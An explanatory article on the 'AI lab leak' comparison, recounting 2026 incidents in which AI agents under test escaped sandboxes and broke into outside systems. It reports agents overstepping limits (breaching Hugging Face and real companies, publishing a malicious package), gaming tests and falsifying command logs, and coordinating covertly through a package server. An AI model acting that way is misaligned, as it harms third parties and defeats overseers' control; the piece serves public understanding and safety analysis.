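# The lab-leak comparison for AI accidents

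## What does it mean to call an AI accident a lab leak?

To call an AI accident a lab leak is to say that something dangerous got out of the laboratory that made or kept it, as a virus might. The comparison spread in July 2026, when OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That week, Hadas Gold wrote in the CNN article *What went wrong* that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict regulations against leaks, but no such rules exist to stop AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with software tools) from getting out in a similar way.

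Both halves of Gold's contrast are a little too strong. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* defines laboratory precautions in the United States, and its publishers describe it as a set of guidelines, although virologists also work under binding law. California has a law on the most capable AI models, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that most governments have balked at mandatory rules on how a company must guard against losing control of its agents. Gold's contrast still holds in a weaker form, because virology has a graded system of precautions, partly backed by law, while AI companies decide most of their precautions for themselves.

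### The parts of the comparison

The comparison has four parts, and the words fit an AI accident only as far as each part has a counterpart there:

- a dangerous thing that somebody made or kept on purpose;
- a barrier around it;
- a failure of the barrier that nobody intended;
- harm to outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

In virology the dangerous thing is a pathogen, and the barrier is containment, meaning the equipment, rooms and working habits that keep the pathogen away from everyone else. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government page, describes the four levels laboratories use to grade containment. Level 1 is for microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and it requires no special equipment. Level 2 is for microbes that pose a moderate risk, and it requires doors that close and lock by themselves and a means of decontaminating waste. Level 3 is for microbes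 that may travel through the air and kill. Staff do all experiments in ventilated or sealed cabinets, and air flows only from the corridor into the laboratory. Level 4 is for life-threatening microbes that spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. Some level 4 laboratories keep the microbe inside a sealed cabinet; in others, staff wear suits with their own air supply and shower before they leave.

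Researchers set the level before the work starts, using a risk assessment that covers what the microbe is, which steps could expose someone to it, and how likely and how severe an infection would then be. The assessment also helps to assign blame after a leak, because an investigator can compare the precautions the work called for with those the laboratory took.

The nearest thing to a containment laboratory for a developer (the company that builds and tests an AI model) is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for example by limiting its internet access or the files it can change. Some sandboxes are stricter than others. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,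 told Gold that stricter sandboxing might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there, instead of running tests in the cloud as people are used to doing. This is good advice, but it comes from one analyst, whereas biosafety levels are published grades.

The model inside the sandbox may be more dangerous than any the public can use. Developers often remove a model's safety guardrails for a test, as Gold explains, to measure everything it can do, and they rely on the sandbox to make this safe. The model is also an agent. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text to a person, it can run commands, and if it finds a path to the internet, it can run them on other people's computers. Those people are the outsiders in the comparison, like the neighbours of a virus laboratory, who have not accepted the risk as its staff have by taking the job. Hugging Face had not agreed to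 be part of OpenAI's test.

The easiest way to see how closely AI accidents correspond to lab leaks is to replace the AI systems with viruses. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, does this by retelling the year's AI incidents as virus leaks. A novel virus escapes from "Lab 1" and infects hosts in a competing laboratory, another reaches Europe, and a rival "Lab 2" turns out to have leaks of its own. Between the episodes, an imagined person in the street wants an investigation, then stricter regulation, then outside oversight, and finally doubts that these people should regulate themselves. These reactions are Rasmussen's guess at what the public would say, and she was also defending her own profession, which in her account puts safety first and takes no catastrophic risks. But the retelling needs few changes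 to make sense. It becomes absurd when the viruses learn to commit plagiarism and academic fraud, because viruses, unlike AI agents, have no tasks to cheat at.

### Three things the phrase can mean

"AI lab leak" could reasonably refer to three different events, but in 2026 people have mostly used it for a model acting outside its sandbox. A newsletter of 22 July, *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, used the phrase in its title but told the story in ordinary computer security terms. In August, IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reported that security researchers had begun to use the term for such failures, though it named none of them. In these events, the model can keep running on the developer's own computers while its commands travel over the network. IBTimes UK pointed out that a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, while an agent needs only an open connection.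 The article treated this as a reason for alarm, but it also means that a developer that notices in time can close the connection.

A copy of the model can also get out. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The best-known early case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that within weeks someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a method of passing files directly between users' computers. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public; Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had until then let people use their newest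 models only through services they controlled.

The LLaMA leak is in one respect closer to a virus leak than anything that happened in July 2026, because no one can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that the risks of openly released models spread irreversibly once the weights are out, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The same is true of leaked weights. But the comparison fits badly in another respect, because someone with access to the LLaMA file chose to share it, which looks more like a breach of trust than a failure of containment. Any harm would also depend on what the people who downloaded the file did with it.

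In its loosest use, "lab leak" would describe a product that a company releases too early. When Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a group of testers in February 2023, the chatbot told a journalist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. GBH's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reported that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said this was not a responsible way to release such a product. Microsoft soon capped the number of questions that a tester could ask in a row. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended the trial by telling Roose that such faults "would be impossible to discover in the lab", a remark quoted in Fortune (2023). He may have been right, but Microsoft released the chatbot deliberately, so calling this a leak loses the idea of a barrier that failed.

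From here on, "AI lab leak", or "escape" for short, means a model acting outside its sandbox, whether or not a copy of the weights also leaves. Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) addresses a separate subject that the phrase could describe more literally, the accidental release of real pathogens from biological research that uses AI.

An escape is less serious than what AI researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A developer that discovers an escape and shuts the model down has regained control. People who fear an AI catastrophe use the lab-leak comparison because they think a developer might not regain control after a later escape.

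### Accident, misuse and structure

The lab-leak comparison applies to accidents, one of the categories into which researchers had sorted AI risks by cause well before 2026. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the usual division at the time as misuse and accident. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, and in the clearest cases maliciously, such as by making a deepfake to cause political disruption. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

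Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both draw attention only to the last step in a chain of causes. They lead people to focus on changing a malicious person's motives or access, or on making an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how technology changes everyone's incentives and how existing incentives make accidents and misuse more likely. They argued that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

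The main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

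A sandbox escape counts as an accident in this scheme, since no person wanted to harm the outside company. Bengio and colleagues' more recent *International AI Safety Report* divides risks in much the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. Its systemic category, which has chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, is narrower than the structural perspective. Some people object to the word "accident", partly because harm can be both unintended and negligent, as commenters argued under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.

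But someone who calls an accident a leak is already looking beyond its last cause, the model's behaviour, to the state of the barrier and whoever was responsible for it. The comparison tends to leave out the pressures on those responsible. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Gold that developers have a strong incentive to do without security controls unless their competitors have them too. If he is right, an escape has structural causes, as the Uber crash did, and a report that blames one careless laboratory will be incomplete.

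### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

Whether the comparison is a good one to use in public depends largely on two claims about framing, the choice of words that directs attention to some features of an event and away from others. In its headline on Gold's article, CNN wrote that an OpenAI model "went rogue", which makes readers think about the model, while "lab leak" presumably makes them think about the laboratory.

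One claim is that the comparison makes the developer's responsibility plain. In law, that responsibility could rest on negligence or strict liability. A developer is negligent if it failed to take the care that a reasonable firm would have taken, and showing this requires saying what reasonable containment would have been. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care, and it may be enough that the dangerous thing was in its keeping. Real laboratory leaks are a clear precedent if courts, governments and the public usually identified the laboratory and held it to account. They are a poor one if investigators often could not agree on the source, or if they agreed and nobody was held to account. The best test of the comparison's effect on an audience would be an experiment in which some people read about an escape described as a leak and others read about the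 same escape in neutral words. Higher blame for the developer in the leak group would support the claim. Equal blame would count against it, even if the blame was high in both groups, because the comparison would have added nothing.

The other claim is that the comparison is polarizing because people still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or had a zoonotic origin, meaning that it passed from animals to people outside any laboratory. The worry is understandable. In August 2026, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, an opinion piece in the conservative newspaper Washington Examiner, said that AI had already seen its own version of lab leaks. It tied them to gain-of-function research, the experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and criticised the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research for the US government, for misjudging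 the risks and benefits of that research. Yet it also argued that only the federal government can put real safeguards on AI, though it rejected anything as drastic as a ban. Rasmussen, who resents what outsiders say about virologists, made the same comparison and also had her imagined public ask for outside oversight. Two writers prove very little, but these two are not an example of the comparison dividing people.

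Here, words are polarizing if they widen the gap between political camps, and they can be unpopular without doing so. Suppose that 70% of one party's voters and 60% of the other's support a rule on AI testing when they read about it in neutral words. If talk of lab leaks lowers support to 60% and 50%, the rule has lost support in both parties, but the talk hasn't polarized them because the gap is still ten points. If the figures become 75% and 45% instead, the gap has tripled, and the claim that the comparison is polarizing is right. For that to happen, people must be divided by party over the origin of COVID-19 and must also carry that division over to AI. Polls can settle whether people are divided, but testing whether they carry the division over requires an experiment. Nobody appears to have published one on the phrase "AI lab leak" as of October 2026, so for now any answer has to rely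 on studies of other words and other disputes.

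## What happened in the AI escapes of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the sandbox where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By 4 August, Claude's developer Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers, had reported cases of their own. Nearly everything the public knows about these events comes from the organisations that ran the tests or suffered the break-ins. The main exception is a study of OpenAI's agents by three outside researchers, but OpenAI set its scope.

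### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Two of the models OpenAI tested took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The other, which was responsible for most of the attack, was a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

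OpenAI had removed several safeguards on purpose. Its released models have standing instructions, automatic reviews, and separate programs called classifiers that stop them from pursuing dangerous hacking. The models under test ran without these safeguards, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models also had "reduced cyber refusals", so they were less likely to refuse a request to hack something. As in other tests of this kind, the aim was to measure the most that a model could do, which helps OpenAI decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

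The sandbox gave each agent a virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them shared access to Artifactory, an internal server that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. An agent that could make this server fetch something other than packages would have a way out of the sandbox.

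### Two months of warnings

Agents had been misusing the package server since May. On 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, which depended on Google Drive files that the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

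Another sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Staff then discovered that agents had given themselves administrator powers over it. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used, revoked their credentials (the keys that give access to an account or system) and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

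OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the message board mattered, and that in hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own dates support Axios' account, since staff had the evidence on 27 June and let the run continue.

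### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages. They also found a new way onto the internet, through another previously unknown flaw in the package server. Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they probably could not do, and they looked for a way to cheat instead. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

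Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they didn't use the method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their study of the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. The agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first evening. Nothing they did at Hugging Face improved their scores.

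The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for there. Hugging Face inferred in its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in its first statement. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation is more convincing, because the agents already had the flags and Hugging Face could not see most of the agents' reasoning. In either case, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and no account suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face.

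The agents first needed a base outside OpenAI, so on 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's servers leaked secrets while processing the dataset and later began to run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one process on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

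By 13 July, they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also taken credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. They changed some of Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached its live service. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

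Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then gave the goal as a reason to continue. When another agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, a different agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

### Who noticed, and when the public heard

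Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort real threats from routine activity, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused to process the attacker's commands, so staff used an openly available Chinese model on their own computers.

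On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems, which the agents had kept attacking after Hugging Face shut them out. During the clean-up on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

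OpenAI went public the next day. People therefore learned of the break-in five days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and learned five days later that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had taken nine days to find out, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not been watching. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

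By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model and closely related models and locked away their weights, but it found another version still running and shut that one down on 29 July. Shutting the models down was enough to stop them because they had never left OpenAI's computers.

### Why the published figures differ

Some accounts date the attack to 9–13 July and others to 11–13 July. The longer period starts with the first action Hugging Face could recover, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still working from the outside application. Dubach dates their entry into Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July, so the shorter period covers only their time inside Hugging Face, about two and a half days.

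Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the longer period and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. An action is a single step, such as a command. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, so more than a quarter of the total came before the agents got in. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677.

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular because it describes one intrusion from the target's side, while the researchers could see the separate runs behind it.

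The figures of 1,200 and 700 are good but not exact estimates. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own commands, though only on a small scale.

The researchers were also not fully independent of the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The researchers say their period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The warnings in May fell outside both periods. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.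 They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Claude did not have to break out of the test environments to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests involved environments from an outside company, Irregular. These environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although Claude's instructions described a simulation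 with no connection. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that guard released versions against misuse, though they kept their safety training.

In the most serious case, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so it found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

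In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The hidden code stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Claude had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

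The last case involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better in this respect, but acknowledges that three incidents in three different tests can't show that.

Anthropic found the cases on 23 and 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic discovered these breaches only because what had happened to a competitor prompted it to review its records.

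### The UK government's tests

AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic had halted its own hacking tests. AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

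AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters against misuse, as Lagonsin also reports. The agents used this permitted connection for things AISI had not asked for, but they did not get past a barrier, so this was an escape only in a weak sense. The attempts all failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it on 4 August.

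AISI's ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is fewer than one in 20,000. These rates can't be used to compare the tests' danger directly, because the two organizations counted different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a large collection of tests. AISI also counted failed attempts, in an evaluation where every agent could go online.

A second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which reported that models in the two sets of tests had sometimes compromised outside systems. AISI says its agents failed, so the successes presumably came from the other organisation's tests.

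### The cases compared

In the table, "actions only" means no copy of the model left. Anthropic says Claude never copied itself out. The May events at OpenAI have their own row because the company took far longer to disclose them than the July attack.

| Case | Choices of the developer or tester | What left | Harm | Who detected it | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Gave agents a shared package server with an internet connection; set tasks they could not do | Actions only | Agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create a Hugging Face repository | An OpenAI team, in late May | About ten weeks, from 26 May to a talk on 5 August |
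| OpenAI, July | Removed hacking safeguards; resumed tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package server | Actions only | Hugging Face lost credentials, private code and some data; agents also used four accounts on other services | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face: three days after cutting off access. OpenAI: ten days after the break-in, one day after making the connection |
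| Anthropic, from April | Removed misuse safeguards; did not check that the internet connection was off | Actions only | Three organisations breached; data and credentials taken; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Six days after it had found all three; about three months after the earliest |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Allowed internet access and switched off misuse filters | Actions only | None known | AISI | About a week |

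In AISI's case, a government tester made the choices, not the companies that had built the models. Anthropic's case is mixed, because Irregular supplied the environments and Anthropic wrongly told Claude in the instructions that it was offline.

### How the companies explain what happened

OpenAI blames both its security and its models. Its August account lists four kinds of behaviour that contributed: cheating on tests, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Training had encouraged some of this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that helped to produce the research model and found that the agents had searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools more often as the run went on, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI was in effect relying on a barrier to contain a model it had made more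 likely to test barriers. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

Anthropic describes its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). This is a fair description of the open internet connection, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. The company had an interest in distinguishing its cases from a competitor's, and its post lists the differences, but it says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

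Both companies had removed safeguards from the models they were testing. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did. If they are right, customers using the released models could not easily have caused these incidents, and the danger came from testing without those safeguards in environments that did not contain the models.

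## Who compares AI accidents to lab leaks, and since when?

People were already arguing in 2002 about whether an AI could escape the computer meant to hold it, but they compared it to a prisoner rather than a microbe. By 2023, AI researchers and companies were borrowing ideas from biosafety, and in July 2026 people began using "lab leak" to describe an actual incident. Those who have made the comparison since then include a CNN reporter, a former Republican politician, a virologist and a Chinese social media account, and they have used it for quite different purposes.

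### A prisoner and its guard

The early argument was about a proposal resembling containment. Some people thought that programmers could safely build a very intelligent AI if they sealed it inside a computer and exchanged only text with it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would persuade someone to let it out. To test this, he played the AI in a private chat while a sceptic played the gatekeeper, who had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse every request. Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, names the first two gatekeepers as Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Both let him out, though he had promised them $10 and $20 if they held firm. He has refused to reveal how he did it and calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

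These exchanges did not draw on biology. The barrier was a person, and it failed when that person changed their mind, whereas a virus cannot persuade a technician to release it. The exchanges also left out technical flaws. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, the AI did not win if the gatekeeper gave it an internet connection meant only for fetching information and it could use that connection to escape. OpenAI's agents escaped in much this way in 2026, through a server meant only for fetching software packages. Yudkowsky knew such routes existed but excluded them because he wanted to test a claim about persuasion.

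The closest thing to a gatekeeper in the 2026 incidents appeared in the UK government's tests. According to IBTimes UK, an agent created fake online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose claim was about an AI far more intelligent than any person.

### What AI safety took from biology

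In 2023, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, to explain how a badly run organisation could cause an AI catastrophe. They discussed it alongside the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. They stressed that a procedural failure and poor maintenance caused the leak even though the facility was state-run and under little competitive pressure. If they are right, ending the commercial race in AI would remove one cause of accidents but would not make developers careful.

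This use of Sverdlovsk depends on how the facility was run and hardly at all on anthrax. Hendrycks and his co-authors made the same argument equally well with a shuttle explosion. They called for a strong safety culture, several independent layers of protection, outside testers, a chief risk officer, and a rule that companies must give evidence of safety before they train a model. These remedies would suit almost any hazardous industry.

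They drew a closer parallel with virology when they discussed "gain-of-function research" on AI, meaning deliberately training a model to be harmful in order to study the danger. They thought this might be prudent only under strict safety procedures and oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack comes close to their description, although OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and cooperative, not harmful. They also warned that a leaked AI system would be nearly impossible to recall. The main parts of the lab-leak comparison were therefore published three years before the escapes.

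Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made "containment" the central idea of *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book for general readers about AI and synthetic biology. Virologists use the word for the barriers around one microbe, but Suleyman used it for a society's ability to control a whole technology, and to stop it if necessary, through laws and treaties as well as technical safety. This is a much larger task than running a secure laboratory, and it lacks the single building and single owner that make a leak easy to picture.

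Anthropic borrowed more from biosafety than anyone else. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels (Anthropic 2023). Anthropic explained soon afterwards that each level requires the company to take stricter precautions if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the version in force from October 2024 required ASL-2 precautions for the models of the time and reserved ASL-3 for more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or doing AI research autonomously.

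Anthropic's AI safety levels kept the most sensible feature of biosafety levels, that precautions should rise with the danger. Researchers who plan to grow anthrax already know roughly what it does to people, but a developer learns what a new AI model can do by training and testing it. Some of the riskiest work may therefore come before anyone knows which level applies. Anthropic recognised this problem and compared it to a world in which each new model of car might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost.

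Anthropic also wrote its own safety levels and could change them, whereas US government agencies publish the biosafety levels. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. That month Steven Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, called Claude 4 a warning sign that AI able to help build bioweapons was coming and could soon be widely available. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a large departure from the biological model, in which a microbe's biosafety level does not depend on competition between laboratories.

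Anthropic's borrowing from biosafety also did not prevent the kind of accident that biosafety levels exist to prevent. When Claude first broke into an outside organisation in April 2026, Anthropic had been using a scheme based on biosafety for more than two and a half years, but it had still failed to check that its test environments were offline.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, from 2025, is the essay that came closest to predicting the 2026 escapes. It starts with a car manufacturer that test-drives a prototype around its own campus. However badly the car is made, it can't hurt pedestrians elsewhere. But a laboratory testing a new pathogen has to keep monitoring conditions such as air pressure, because the pathogen might leak. The essay compares AI companies to the laboratory because they use unreleased models for important work, including writing the code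 that secures the companies' own systems.

A model that writes security code could weaken its own barrier, a risk with no equivalent in a biology lab, where the pathogen does not maintain the ventilation that keeps it in. The essay therefore proposes that companies at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of deception, and follow up on worrying patterns. Later they should add systems that can step in while a model is working. OpenAI's experience suggests that following up is the hard part, since its staff traced the alert of 27 June 2026 to its cause and let the run continue.

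One commenter on the essay called the comparison a "cached analogy", meaning one used out of habit, and suggested test flights instead, since a new aeroplane must eventually fly over other people. The writer replied that a crash would not convey the possibility of breaching containment irreparably. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* makes a broader objection, arguing that the differences between biological and AI risks are much more compelling than the similarities. It acknowledges that comparisons between the two are often useful and have directly inspired policies, presumably including Anthropic's levels.

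### After the escapes of July 2026

Until then, people comparing AI with biology had written mostly for others who worked on AI. Gold brought the comparison to a general audience in a CNN article the week of OpenAI's announcement. The comparison seems to have been her own, since none of the experts she quoted made it. She did not propose a particular law, but her contrast with the rules for virologists will probably lead readers to conclude that AI developers need rules too.

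Gold's experts mostly asked for better engineering. Jessica Ji wanted stricter sandboxes and a way for companies to turn off a model's network access by hand during risky tests. The manual switch would be useful only if someone decided to use it. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, told Gold that misaligned AI systems would commit crimes without strong safeguards.

The shortest version of the comparison came from China on 26 July. In *以前都是细菌猴子老鼠跑出实验室，现在AI也能跑出实验室了，漂亮国可以的*, the account 闻新洞察 (2026) joked that bacteria, monkeys and mice used to run out of laboratories and now AI could do it too, then congratulated the United States, under a mocking nickname, with three thumbs-up symbols. The rest of the post is a video and a hashtag about an American loss-of-control accident. It proposes no policy, does not mention COVID-19, and takes from biology only the embarrassment of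 losing track of what a laboratory keeps. A single post is very weak evidence of Chinese opinion, but it shows that someone could use the comparison to ridicule a country as easily as to criticise a company.

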